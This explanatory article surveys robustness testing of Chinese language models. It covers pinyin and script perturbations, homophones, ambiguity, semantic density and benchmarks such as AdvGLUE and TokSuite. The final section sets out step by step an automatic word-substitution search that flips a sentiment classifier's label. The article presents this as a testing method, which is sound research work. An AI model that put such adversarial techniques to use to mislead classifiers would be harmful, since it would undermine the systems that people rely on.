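# Robustness testing of Chinese language models: ambiguity, semantic density and the lack of multi-dimensional benchmarks

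## What a robustness test is, and what is said to be missing for Chinese

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text or answer a question. Developers usually judge one by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a robustness test, the tester takes questions of the same kind and alters them in ways that should not change the correct answer, such as adding a typing error, substituting a synonym or reordering the answer options, then counts how many answers go wrong as a result. Robustness is the extent to which a model's answers stay correct and consistent under these changes.

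Researchers developed much of the robustness-testing method using English. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Evaluation Framework for Chinese Large Language Models*, argued that models need to be more robust to handle Chinese and that few studies address this. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about written Chinese and partly on what one counts as a proper test.

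### One question in several versions

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, built a robustness test out of very easy questions. One of them is "The capital of France is", with Paris, London, Berlin and Rome as the options. Native speakers translated the questions from English into Chinese and three other languages and then wrote changed versions. In Chinese, the France question and some possible variants look like this:

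| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in simplified characters | 法国的首都是 ("The capital of France is") | 巴黎 (Paris) |
| Traditional characters | 法國的首都是 | Paris |
| Pinyin (Latin letters) without tone marks | fa guo de shou du shi | Paris |
| Reworded | 法国的首都是哪座城市? ("Which city is the capital of France?") | Paris |
| One character replaced | 德国的首都是 ("The capital of Germany is") | 柏林 (Berlin) |

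A perturbation is a deliberate change made to an input to test robustness. The changes to traditional script and Latin letters are format perturbations, which alter the input's appearance or layout. The rewording is a semantic perturbation, which changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning. All of them are valid for this item because competent readers still give the original correct answer. Replacing 法 with 德 is not valid because it changes the correct answer to Berlin, even though it alters only one character, as the switch to traditional script does here.

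A model fails the test if it picks Paris for the original and London for the pinyin version. If it picks London both times, the item shows only that the model does not know the capital of France. Testers therefore want high clean accuracy first, meaning that the model answers most of the unchanged items correctly. Altıntaş and colleagues tested candidate questions on 14 small models of their own and kept those that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. The models averaged 92% on the Chinese originals. They lost on average 11% of that accuracy with traditional characters and 60% with toneless pinyin. The pinyin loss leaves them at roughly 37%, not very far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models were trained on text in simplified characters, where pinyin sentences are rare, so part of the loss probably comes from unfamiliarity with the script.

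Some studies instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a perturbation produces the failure the tester is looking for. Studies define attempts and failures differently, so their rates are rarely directly comparable.

### Fixed meaning and ambiguity

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this kind of stability testing from software engineering to language, with a method named CheckList. In its invariance tests, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer. For instance, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program labels the tweet as positive or negative. One commercial service failed 20.8% of these place-name tests.

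*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) describes CheckList as comparing a pair of outputs with each other instead of checking a single output. The tester therefore doesn't need an answer key, but a model can pass by making the same mistake twice. This is why the definition of robustness above requires answers to be correct as well as consistent.

A model can also pass a robustness test by giving the same answer every time. One that answered "Paris" to every question about capitals would look perfectly robust on the France item but fail the Germany version. Ribeiro and colleagues call this kind of test, where the change should move the answer in a known direction, a directional expectation test. In one, they added insults such as "You are lame" to tweets and required that the sentiment score not become more positive. For the same commercial service, the score became more positive in 34.6% of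 cases. These results are from 2019 and 2020 and do not describe current systems, but the design is still sound, because a test that rewards a model for ignoring small edits should also include some small edits that matter.

In all these cases the input has one meaning, which the tester knows. Ambiguous input needs a different kind of test. The Chinese sentence 鸡不吃了 (jī bù chī le) can mean that the chicken has stopped eating, or that somebody does not want any more chicken. Chinese allows the speaker to leave out "I", so the sentence doesn't show whether the chicken is eating or being eaten. A model asked who has stopped eating should give both readings or ask for context, and it fails if it confidently treats one reading as the only one. Adding a single character, 我 ("I"), gives 鸡我不吃了, which can only mean that somebody is declining chicken, so a model that still hedges has failed.

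In a fixed-meaning test, the model should give a stable answer, while in an ambiguity test it should recognise that no single answer is warranted. An ambiguous item included in a fixed-meaning test by mistake will produce false failures. The model's answer may fit one reading before the edit and the other after it, and the scorer will record an error even though two careful people might have disagreed in the same way.

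### Written Chinese, for readers who do not know it

A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable and usually has some meaning of its own. Most words are one or two characters long. Chinese writing puts no spaces between words, so the reader has to work out where each word begins and ends, which is called word segmentation. For example, 法国的首都是 divides into 法国 (France), 的 (a particle much like "'s"), 首都 (capital) and 是 (is). Some sentences are harder to segment than this example.

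Mandarin, the standard spoken language, is tonal, so the pitch of a syllable helps determine which word it is. Pinyin, the standard romanisation, marks tones with accents, as in mā, má, mǎ and mà. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (Zheng and Zhou, 2026) counts about 1,300 distinct syllables, including tones, against 8,105 characters in the official table of standard characters, an average of about six characters per syllable. Homophones, which sound alike but are written differently, are therefore very common. Quánlì may be 全力 ("with full effort"), 权利 ("rights") or 权力 ("power"), and "he", "she" and "it" are all pronounced tā.

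Zheng and Zhou measured the overlap by building two vocabularies of 64,000 entries from Chinese Wikipedia, one in characters and one in pinyin with tone marks. About 40,000 of the Chinese entries had a counterpart in the pinyin vocabulary, and about a fifth of those shared their counterpart with at least one other Chinese entry. In the most extreme case, 41 Chinese entries shared a single pinyin entry.

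For a tester this means that the same perturbation can be valid for one item and invalid for another. Pinyin does no harm to the France question. It would ruin a question whose answer options included both 权利 and 权力. Zheng and Zhou ran into the problem themselves when they assembled 1,000 pairs of words that share a pronunciation apart from tone. In 229 of the pairs the two words became identical even with the tone marks written in, and no model or human could have told them apart. (They had picked the pairs for their similarity, so the figure does not say how often this happens in ordinary text.)

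Chinese is also written in two scripts. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. "To eat a meal" is 吃饭 in simplified characters and 吃飯 in traditional ones. Many characters are the same in both scripts, and an educated reader of one can usually make out the other, but to a computer 饭 and 飯 are as distinct as any two characters. In one example from *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool that searches very large text collections for similar meanings, a query in traditional characters returned mostly traditional text. The same query in simplified characters returned mostly simplified text, although some matches were in the other script.

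Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, single characters or fragments of a character. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a list of values that represents the token in its calculations. This process doesn't use the character's shape, so a text-only model has to learn any connection between 国 and 國 from the text around them.

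Tokenizers differ greatly in how many tokens they use for Chinese text. Altıntaş and colleagues compared 14 tokenizers and found averages from 1.16 to 5.00 tokens per Chinese word. The highest figure belongs to ByT5, which splits text into bytes, the units in which computers store it. The 14 models in the study were alike except for their tokenizers, so differences in robustness between them should come from the tokenizer. The models did differ in robustness, but the study found no significant correlation between measures such as tokens per word and performance on its benchmark.

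Tokens also explain why an invisible change to the text may still matter. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports inserting variation selectors, which are normally invisible codes, into the input of the model Qwen3-30B. The model's accuracy was 67.1% with one kind of selector but fell to 2.2% with random draws from all 256 kinds. Invisible characters are not always so harmful. When Altıntaş and colleagues put zero-width characters into their Chinese questions, the average loss was about zero.

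### Two English benchmarks

Two English benchmarks gave the field much of its vocabulary. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 methods of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a well-known collection of tests of English understanding. The resulting benchmark, AdvGLUE, has three levels of perturbation:

- word-level changes, such as synonyms and typos ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish");
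- sentence-level changes, such as a new syntactic structure or an irrelevant web address at the end;
- examples written by people to trip up a model.

ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.16 on GLUE to 41.69 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, which scored highest of the tested models on AdvGLUE, fell from 92.67 to 60.86. These figures are close to worst-case because Wang and colleagues kept only the machine-made examples that fooled several models.

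They also had people check the machine-made examples, which may be the more lasting part of the work. According to the body of the paper, automatic filters first removed 60–80% of the examples, for failing to fool the other models or for altering too many words. Five annotators then judged each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their answer had to match the original. Of the examples they judged, 30–40% were dropped because annotators disagreed and another 20–30% because the right answer had changed. The abstract therefore overstates the problem when it says that around 90% of generated examples change the meaning or mislead annotators. Still, half or more of the examples that people checked failed, even in English, where the tools for such edits were most mature.

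In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the prompt, the instruction that tells a model what to do, rather than the question. They produced 4,788 altered prompts at the character, word, sentence and semantic levels. Replacing words reduced performance the most. The paper's text gives the average loss as 39%, but its results table gives 31% and 33% for the two methods of word replacement. Models differed widely, with GPT-4 losing 8% on average and Vicuna, a small open model, 69%. The study used Chinese only indirectly. For the semantic level, Zhu and colleagues wrote prompts in six languages, including Chinese, and translated them into English to obtain slightly foreign phrasing. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025), which proposes a way of writing prompts that withstand typos, still describes language models as highly sensitive to them.

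### The claim about Chinese

Yang and colleagues, who tested five Chinese models, describe the gap in two sentences of their related-work section. They first write that the ambiguity and "high semantic density" of Chinese place greater demands on robustness, yet "relevant studies remain rare". Semantic density loosely means how much meaning a short stretch of text carries, which here most naturally means meaning per character. They then write that existing research mostly looks at isolated perturbations, either semantic or format-based, and lacks comprehensive evaluation across several dimensions. Such an evaluation would cover several kinds of perturbation, and ideally several tasks and strengths of perturbation, and report the results for each separately.

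That combines three independent claims, about the Chinese language, the number of studies, and the design of those studies. Yang and colleagues do not survey the literature, count the Chinese studies, measure ambiguity or define semantic density. They name AdvGLUE and some tests on Meta's LLaMA models as representative earlier work, and wrongly describe AdvGLUE as cross-lingual. This mistake weakens their argument, since a cross-lingual AdvGLUE would have made the gap smaller.

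*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 benchmarks and classifies six under robustness. One of the six, CIF-Bench, is Chinese and tests whether models follow instructions. This independent count fits the description of such studies as "rare", but six out of 283 is a small share for all languages together, so the shortage is hardly specific to Chinese. The count is also incomplete, because the survey includes only benchmarks that Ni, Chen and colleagues consider representative.

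The claim about design dates from April 2025, and TokSuite appeared that December. TokSuite's Chinese part has 485 items and 18 types of perturbation, including pinyin, traditional script, colloquial wording and switching between languages, which goes well beyond an isolated perturbation. But nearly all the items are based on 40 questions as easy as the one about France, so the range of tasks is very narrow.

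## How ambiguity and semantic density complicate a Chinese test

Yang and colleagues argued that ambiguity and semantic density make Chinese harder for a model, but measured neither. Density is easier to start with because information theory, the mathematical study of communication, has a standard way to calculate how much information a symbol conveys.

### Density per character and per syllable

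The calculation starts from how often each symbol occurs. If p(x) is the share of a text that symbol x makes up, the entropy of the symbols is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Cook (2019), in *Chinese character entropy*, applied the formula to a frequency list of 9,933 Chinese characters and obtained 9.56 bits per character, against 3.9 bits per letter for English. Guessing a character is therefore about as hard as choosing among 750 equally likely options, compared with about 15 for an English letter. The figure for Chinese would be 13.3 bits if all the characters on the list were equally common, but it is lower because the 1,000 most common account for 89% of use.

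A Chinese character thus carries about two and a half times as much information as an English letter, but this does not measure meaning. The question stem 法国的首都是 has six characters, or about 57 bits. Its English equivalent, "The capital of France is", has the same meaning but 20 letters, or 78 bits. The totals differ because the formula treats every symbol as independent of its neighbours. For example, the letters "ce" are almost certain after "Fran", yet the formula counts them in full.

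The entropy rate corrects for this by measuring how unpredictable each symbol is, given the text before it. *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016) cites English estimates of between about 1 and 1.75 bits per character. The mathematician Claude Shannon, for instance, got 1.3 bits by having people guess the next character in a biography of Thomas Jefferson. For Chinese, a comparable estimate can be derived from a small language model that Zheng and Zhou trained on Chinese Wikipedia. Its perplexity was 9.14 per character, so on average it was as uncertain as if choosing among nine equally likely characters. That is 3.2 bits, a third of Cook's figure, and a better model would lower it further. Going by these estimates, a Chinese character carries between 1.8 and 3.2 times as much information as an English one, though the texts and methods differ.

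The most direct way to measure meaning is to compare whole texts that say the same thing. Language Log's *Information content of text in English and Chinese* describes doing this by compressing a text and its translation and comparing the file sizes. Compression should remove most of the differences in spelling and encoding, but it is imperfect. In an experiment reported in Language Log's *Is English more efficient than Chinese after all?*, a contributor inserted a space after every character in about a gigabyte of Wikipedia. This added no information, yet the compressed file grew by 22.5%. The contributor advised assuming, until somebody has a better argument, that a text and its translation are equally informative. On that assumption, their relative meaning per character depends only on their lengths. The France stem takes 6 characters in Chinese and 24 in English, counting spaces, so the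 Chinese is four times as dense.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of unit, since a character stands for a whole syllable and a letter does not. Languages differ less when measured by the syllable. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that languages differ in how much information a syllable carries, but their speakers transmit information at similar rates, about 39 bits per second. A press release from CNRS, France's national research centre, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, gives the range for the study's 17 languages as 5 to 8 bits per syllable, so a syllable in one carries at most 1.6 times as much information as a syllable in another. People speak faster when syllables carry less, at nearly eight syllables a second in the least dense languages and about five in the densest. ScienceBlog's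 *Similar information rates across languages despite divergent speech rates* places Chinese among the dense, slowly spoken languages.

Reading follows the same pattern. Per Square Mile's *Which reads faster, Chinese or English?* (2011) reports that readers of English take in seven or eight letters at a glance, while readers of Chinese take in 2.6 characters. In one study, they read at almost the same speed, 382 words per minute in English and the equivalent of 386 in Chinese.

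None of these measures separates differences in meaning from differences in writing. *The Entropy of English vs. Chinese* gives the example of "Stephen" and "Steven", which take extra bits to distinguish in writing although many speakers pronounce them alike. Entropy counts this difference in the same way as the difference between "rights" and "power".

Semantic density matters in testing mainly because it changes how much of a text one edit alters. Replacing one symbol in the France stem alters 17% of the Chinese version and 4% of the English one. Chinese errors can also be harder to notice. A reader spots and corrects "captial" because it is not an English word, but a wrong Chinese character is still a character and may well form another real word, as when 车站 ("station") becomes 车展 ("auto show"). A rule such as "change 10% of the characters" is therefore much harsher in Chinese, even if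 the language as a whole is no harder to process.

### Where a second reading comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that "ambiguous" can mean doubtful or having several meanings. This section uses only the second sense. A reader can be certain that a sentence has two meanings, and a model's uncertainty about its answer does not show that it has detected either one.

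Linguists do not agree on how to classify Chinese ambiguities. In *A Reanalysis of the Types of Ambiguities in Modern Chinese*, Liu and Gong (2020) found that earlier schemes used different criteria and vague definitions, and proposed five classes: phonetic, lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. The table below groups ambiguities by cause, because test writers need to know what creates the second reading. Its last four examples come from *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

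| Cause | Chinese | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word boundaries | 乒乓球拍卖完了 | The table-tennis balls have been auctioned off | The table-tennis bats are sold out |
| A word with several senses | 她喜欢杜鹃 | She likes cuckoos | She likes azaleas |
| A word that can be noun or verb | 翻译文件 | To translate documents | Translated documents |
| An omitted subject or object | 反对的是少数人 | Those who object are a minority | Those they object to are a minority |
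| Phrase structure | 关于老师的意见 | Opinions about the teacher | About the teacher's opinions |
| Phrase structure | 小型宠物商店 | A small shop for pets | A shop for small pets |

The first example is ambiguous because the character 拍 can be the end of 乒乓球拍 ("table-tennis bat") or the beginning of 拍卖 ("to auction"). A speaker would normally show which is meant with a short pause, but nothing in the written sentence marks that pause.

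Homophones are clear on paper, so they complicate a text-based test only when the tester converts the text to pinyin. Leaving out the tone marks makes the problem worse. In Zheng and Zhou's comparison of vocabularies, the share of matched Chinese entries that had the same pinyin as another entry rose from about a fifth to 38% without tones, and a single pinyin entry stood for as many as 77 Chinese entries.

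The word 翻译 can mean "translate" or "translation", and Chinese has no endings like "-ed" or "-ing" to show which is meant. In 反对的是少数人, the writer names only one group, so the minority could be objecting or being objected to. In the phrase-structure examples, the two readings differ only in how the words are grouped. 关于老师的意见 is either "[about the teacher] opinions" or "about [the teacher's opinions]".

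### Potential ambiguity

The Chinese linguist Feng Zhiwei set out potential ambiguity theory in papers published in 1989 and 1995. As Mo and colleagues explain it, certain grammatical structures permit two readings in principle, but both appear only when the words in them meet particular conditions. In their English example, "saw the child with a telescope" has two readings, because the telescope may belong to the child or be the instrument of seeing. "Saw the child with a bag" has the same structure but only one sensible reading, since nobody uses a bag to see.

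Feng listed 18 such structures in Chinese and the conditions that trigger the ambiguity. One consists of a verb, a quantity and a noun, as in 分析了十分钟数据. Here "ten minutes" may be how long somebody analysed the data or how much data there was. If the quantity is ten pages instead (分析了十页数据), it can only mean how much data there was. In CHA-Gen, a set of test sentences that Mo and colleagues built on the theory, only 33 of the 686 sentences with this structure are ambiguous.

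The conditions for ambiguity can be quite specific. Jin (2024), in *The Restrictive Relation between Ambiguous Structures and Absolutive Case*, examined five types of noun phrase. In four of them, the noun can be either the actor or the target of the action. The fifth type is two nouns in a row, and according to Jin it becomes ambiguous when both nouns denote something capable of acting, because each can then be the actor or the target. Mo and colleagues give an example of this pattern, 牛奶面包, that can mean "milk bread" or "milk and bread", even though neither milk nor bread can act. The same pattern can thus be ambiguous in different ways under different conditions, so a tester should not expect any list of conditions to be complete.

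This matters for perturbations that swap one word for another. 关于食堂的意见 can only mean "opinions about the canteen", since canteens do not hold opinions. If a tester replaces "canteen" with "teacher", much as Ribeiro and colleagues replaced one place name with another, the phrase keeps its grammar and still sounds natural, but it now has two readings. Software that checks only the sentence pattern would miss the difference, so a person has to read the altered item.

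### How far native speakers agree on word boundaries

Even careful readers differ over where Chinese words begin and end. Sproat, Shih and colleagues (1996), in *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese*, gave 100 randomly chosen sentences (4,372 characters) to three native speakers from Taiwan and three from mainland China, and asked them to mark every place where they might plausibly pause when reading aloud. To measure agreement between each pair of speakers, they treated one speaker's division as the standard, then averaged the share of the other speaker's words that matched it and the share of the standard's words that the other speaker had found.

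Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 and averaged 0.76, where 1 would mean identical divisions. Regional habits do not explain the spread very well, because one of the mainland speakers agreed more closely with all three Taiwanese speakers than with either of the other mainlanders. The program that Sproat and colleagues were testing reached 0.75 against the human speakers, which is close to the speakers' average agreement with each other. They also cite a 1994 experiment in which Wu and Fung compared a program's segmentation of a text with those of eight people working independently. Of the words the program found, 90% matched at least one person's segmentation, but only 30% matched all eight.

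These numbers probably make the problem look more serious than it is for most tests. People do not pause at every word boundary, and dividing a sentence differently often leaves its meaning intact. A reader who treats 法国的 ("France's") as one word and a reader who splits it into 法国 and 的 will both answer "Paris". The disagreement matters when the answer or the score depends on how the words are divided. A question about how many words a sentence contains may have no firm answer, and the share of words changed by a perturbation also depends on the segmentation. Changing one word in the France stem changes a quarter of its words if 法国的 is split and a third if it is kept whole.

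A tester can avoid this problem by adopting a written standard. Sproat and colleagues mention three that existed by 1995, none of them universally used. A standard makes the answer key exact, but a model that divides the text in another sensible way will lose marks for not following it.

Personal names are an exception, since Sproat and colleagues hold that a name has only one correct boundary. That boundary can still be hard to find. Their program failed to recognise the name Lin Yanggang because the name's three characters are also ordinary words, meaning "wood", "ocean" and "harbour".

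### Training models on characters and on pinyin

Chinese characters distinguish many words that sound the same. To measure how much a model gains from this, Zheng and Zhou trained language models from scratch on the same Chinese Wikipedia text, written either in characters or in pinyin with tone marks. All the models had the same design and 134 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

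With Zheng and Zhou's tokenizers, pinyin needed about 10% more tokens than characters for the same text. A comparison can therefore hold constant either the number of tokens or the amount of text, and they ran both kinds. One pinyin version processed 1.78 billion tokens, as many as the character model, and so went through the text 3.65 times instead of four. The other processed 1.95 billion tokens and completed all four passes. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

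| Measure | Characters | Pinyin, same number of tokens | Pinyin, same amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per original character (lower is better) | 9.14 | 10.53 | 10.36 |
| Choosing the right word over a similar-sounding one | 96.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Choosing it over a different-sounding word equally distant in meaning | 97.3% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Choosing it over a random word | 98.6% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
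| Preferring the acceptable sentence of a pair | 68.4% | 61.2% | 61.8% |

Zheng and Zhou produced the pinyin automatically from the characters, so it cannot contain more information than the characters, and an ideal predictor would find it at least as easy to predict. The higher perplexity must therefore mean that the models learned less from pinyin than from characters. The tokenizer may be part of the reason. When Zheng and Zhou built tokenizers that started from whole characters and whole syllables, pinyin needed slightly fewer tokens than characters. They did not train any language models with those tokenizers, so it is unknown whether the difference in perplexity would have persisted.

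Homophones explain only a little of the gap. With a similar-sounding distractor, the pinyin models did about 7 points worse than the character model. With a different-sounding distractor at the same distance in meaning, they did 6 to 6.5 points worse, so the similarity in sound widened the gap by roughly one point. This comparison leaves out the 229 pairs that became identical in pinyin.

The loss was much more uneven in grammar. The last row of the table comes from ZhoBLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with one sentence that is acceptable Chinese and one that is not. On pairs that depend on word order, such as passives and relative clauses, accuracy fell only from 77% to about 72%. On pairs that test words like "any", which are acceptable only in certain contexts, it fell from 80% to about 51%, which is no better than guessing. On pronoun pairs it fell from 55% to 33% or less, largely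 because "he" and "she" are both tā in pinyin, which made many of the pairs identical. When Zheng and Zhou removed those pairs, the pinyin models scored 50% and 46%, against 57% for characters. The pinyin models did better in a few categories, including questions, but most of those results were close to chance.

The study may also help explain Altıntaş and colleagues' finding that models lost 60% of their accuracy when easy questions appeared in toneless pinyin. Zheng and Zhou's models, which were trained on pinyin, stayed within about seven points of the character model on most measures. The tasks and the treatment of tone differ, but the contrast suggests that most of the loss comes from unfamiliarity with pinyin rather than from the information it omits. A tester would need to separate these two effects to measure whether a model copes with lost information.

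### What models know about a character's shape and sound

*Density* can also refer to how many kinds of information a single character holds. The character 江 ("river") contains the water radical 氵. A radical is the component dictionaries use to file a character, and it often hints at the meaning. Other components may hint at the pronunciation. Yu, Dong and He (2025) call this property "rich semantics" and test language models on it in *Evaluating the Rich Semantic Capabilities of Chinese Characters in Large Language Models*, presented at CCL, the Chinese national conference on computational linguistics.

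The tests cover 6,763 characters from a Chinese national standard, with four questions about each, on its structure, radical, pronunciation and number of strokes. Another 143 items cover characters with several pronunciations, such as 乐, which means "happy" when read lè and "music" when read yuè. A further 86 multiple-choice items require picking the component that belongs to a given character. The ten models tested were Qwen-14B, GPT-3.5 and eight models with around seven billion parameters.

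| Task | Average of ten models | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (for example, left and right halves) | 36.4% | 46.7% |
| Radical | 49.6% | 76.3% |
| Pronunciation | 40.8% | 72.9% |
| Number of strokes | 12.0% | 34.2% |
| Pronunciation in context | 53.8% | 87.4% |
| Components, from four options | 49.3% | 53.5% |

The models were weakest on strokes, which is unsurprising because they process characters as numbers, not images. Models that were better at identifying the pronunciations of isolated characters also tended to be better at choosing the right pronunciation in context, with a correlation of 0.95 across the ten models. Yu and colleagues consider choosing the right pronunciation important for understanding, because a different pronunciation often means a different word.

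A wrong answer in a Chinese test does not always mean that the model lacks the knowledge, because scores depend partly on how the question is asked. When Yu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in English, its accuracy on pronunciation rose from 50% to 83%, mainly because it stopped adding pronunciations that do not exist. Qwen-7B's accuracy on structure, however, fell from 27% to 7%.

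Larger models did far better on a second set of tasks. Yu and colleagues described a character, sometimes a nonexistent one, by its parts and asked for its structure, radical or most likely pronunciation. Given 木 as a clue to the meaning and 直 (zhí) as a clue to the sound, the model should answer "zhi". Qwen2.5-72B answered 94% of these pronunciation questions correctly, DeepSeek V3 82% and GPT-4o 61%. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.3%, which seems to reflect a misunderstanding of the task more than its knowledge. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

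Knowledge of pronunciation affects how to interpret a failed robustness item. When a writer types the wrong homophone, a human reader can often recover the intended word by sounding out the text. A model that has not learned how the characters sound must rely on context alone. When a model fails on a homophone, the tester needs a separate check to tell whether it had not learned the pronunciation or had learned it and still failed.

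### Whether Chinese is harder than English

Mo and colleagues make the usual argument for greater difficulty, which is that Chinese depends more on context than English, so a sentence without enough context is more likely to have several plausible readings. The examples above seem to support this. English has spaces between words, verb endings, and sentences that normally need a subject, which rule out several of the double readings that Chinese permits.

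But any list of Chinese ambiguities with English translations will give this impression, because the translations have to differ for the ambiguity to show. English ambiguities can also disappear in Chinese. The child with the telescope is no longer ambiguous, because a speaker has to say either "using a telescope" before the verb or "carrying a telescope" before the child. *Ambiguity in Language* gives the example of "cousin", which corresponds to eight Chinese words, depending on the cousin's sex, whether they are older or younger than the speaker, and which side of the family they come from. Strictly speaking, "cousin" is general rather than ambiguous, but somebody translating a test into Chinese must still choose one of the eight. Some ambiguities exist in both languages, such as "small pet shop" (小型宠物商店).

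Ambiguity is not peculiar to Chinese. Mo and colleagues call it universal in human language, citing a 2012 paper by Piantadosi and colleagues. This is to be expected, because ambiguity lets a language use the same short word for several things when the context shows which one is meant. Without it, a language would need many more words, or longer ones.

Context seems to settle most cases. Jin argues that a noun phrase with two possible readings out of context has only one in a specific situation. Even Zheng and Zhou's very small pinyin models, using only the surrounding sentence, chose the right word over a similar-sounding one 89% of the time. Spoken Chinese has no characters to distinguish its homophones, yet Coupé and colleagues found that speech conveys information at about the same rate across very different languages.

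*Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* compares how quickly a compression program gets better at predicting a text as it processes more of it, using 20 collections of text in six languages, including Chinese and English. The program improved at approximately the same speed in all six, so the paper concludes that all languages seem equally hard to learn. This result applies to compression programs working on long, intact texts. Neither it nor the result on speech rates shows how many errors a language model makes when somebody alters a short question.

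The case for Chinese being harder is strongest for short questions. In a conversation or a newspaper article, the reader knows who is speaking and what has already come up. A test item is often a single sentence, so it lacks the context that would decide between two readings. If Chinese leaves more to context than English does, removing that context should produce more ambiguous items in Chinese. None of these studies tested this, which would require giving native readers matched Chinese and English questions and counting how many in each language have more than one reading.

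## Changing characters and words without changing the meaning

A tester who edits a short question has to make sure that the correct answer stays the same. The table shows five common ways to change Chinese characters and words, each with one example that most readers would still understand as intended and one that changes the meaning.

| Change | Usually harmless | Changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
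| Homophone | 已经 ("already") → 以经, both yǐjīng | 权利 ("rights") → 权力 ("power"), both quánlì |
| Look-alike character | 今天 ("today") → 令天, not a word | 十元 ("ten yuan") → 千元 ("a thousand yuan") |
| Pinyin without tones | 首都 ("capital") → shoudu | 买车 ("buy a car") → mai车, which could also be 卖车 ("sell a car") |
| Synonym | 好看 ("good-looking") → 漂亮 ("pretty") | 骄傲 ("proud") → 自大 ("conceited") |
| Reordering | 首都 ("capital") → 都首, not a word | 牛奶 ("milk") → 奶牛 ("dairy cow") |

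The homophone pair in the right-hand column is the most troublesome because it looks like an ordinary typing error. Many people type Chinese by entering pinyin and picking from a list of characters, so they often pick the wrong one. Suppose a tester changes 公民有哪些权利? ("What rights do citizens have?") to 公民有哪些权力? ("What powers do citizens have?"). The second question also makes sense, but it has a different answer. A model that lists powers has understood the question, but a scorer using the original answer key will mark it wrong.

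The same swap does little harm in 他侵犯了我的权利 ("He violated my rights"). People don't normally talk about violating somebody's power, so a reader will assume it's a typo and correct it. A list of approved or banned word pairs would therefore not be enough, because the effect of a swap depends on the sentence.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning when the word has more than one sense. 骄傲 can mean either "proud" or "conceited", and a dictionary may list 自大 as a synonym even though it matches only the second sense. Using 自大 in place of 骄傲 in a sentence that means "I am proud of him" would therefore change the meaning.

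### How an automatic search builds a perturbed item

Writing such items by hand is slow. Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, adapted an automatic search from English to Chinese and applied it to sentiment classification, in which a model labels a text as positive or negative. One of their examples is a shopping review containing 屏幕色彩非常糟糕,不建议购买 ("The screen's colours are terrible, I do not recommend buying it"). The model under test labelled the review negative with 95% confidence. The search works like this:

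1. A segmentation program called Jieba divides the review into words, such as 屏幕 ("screen") and 糟糕 ("terrible").
2. The search replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and records how confident the model still is in the original label. It ranks the words by how far they reduce that confidence.
3. Starting with the most important word, it collects possible replacements.
4. Filters discard replacements that appear to change the meaning too much.
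5. The search keeps the remaining replacement that does most to reduce the model's confidence. If the label has changed, it stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next word.

The importance of a word xᵢ is

score(xᵢ) = 1 − P(original label | the text with xᵢ replaced by the placeholder)

For instance, if the model's confidence in "negative" were 40% without 糟糕 and 94% without 屏幕, the scores would be 0.60 and 0.06, and the search would start with 糟糕. In the actual example, replacing only 糟糕 with 下乘 ("second-rate") made the model label the review positive with 85% confidence, even though the reviewer still advises against buying the product.

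Ranking the words greatly reduces the number of times the model has to be run. A text of n words with S possible replacements for each has (S + 1)ⁿ − 1 altered versions, or about 60 million for ten words with five replacements each. Ranking the words and then replacing them one at a time takes ten runs for the ranking and at most fifty for the replacements. However, this search can miss a combination that would have worked, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that the model is robust on that text.

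Other researchers have refined the ranking. *AdaptiveWordBug* combines several importance scores and adjusts their weights for each text. *针对中文文本分类的多模态对抗样本生成方法* ("A multimodal method of generating adversarial examples for Chinese text classification"; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also considers how much a language model's predictions vary when it fills in the missing word.

### Why English tools need adapting

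English searches can skip the segmentation step, but in Chinese, segmentation mistakes affect every later step. If a search treated 首都 ("capital") as two separate characters, it might replace 都, which on its own usually means "all", with 全, another character for "all", and produce the meaningless 首全.

Chinese also needs different sources of replacement words. English searches often take synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations. Liu and colleagues instead used Open HowNet, which describes Chinese words by their sememes, the smallest units of meaning, and took the five words whose sememes best matched the original's. They also used a masked language model, which predicts words to fill a gap in a sentence. Many such models for Chinese fill in only one character at a time, so Liu and colleagues chose XLM-RoBERTa, which can predict longer words.

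They also added two methods specific to Chinese. One replaces a character with a homophone and the other with a character that shares part of its shape. The two methods overlap because characters that share a component often sound alike. One look-alike example changed 彩票 ("lottery ticket") to 踩票, though 彩 and 踩 are both pronounced cǎi. The homophone method ignored tones. It changed 死机 ("to crash", of a phone) to 四机 ("four machine"), although 死 is sǐ and 四 is sì. A fifth method combined the other four, trying all of them on a word before moving on to the next.

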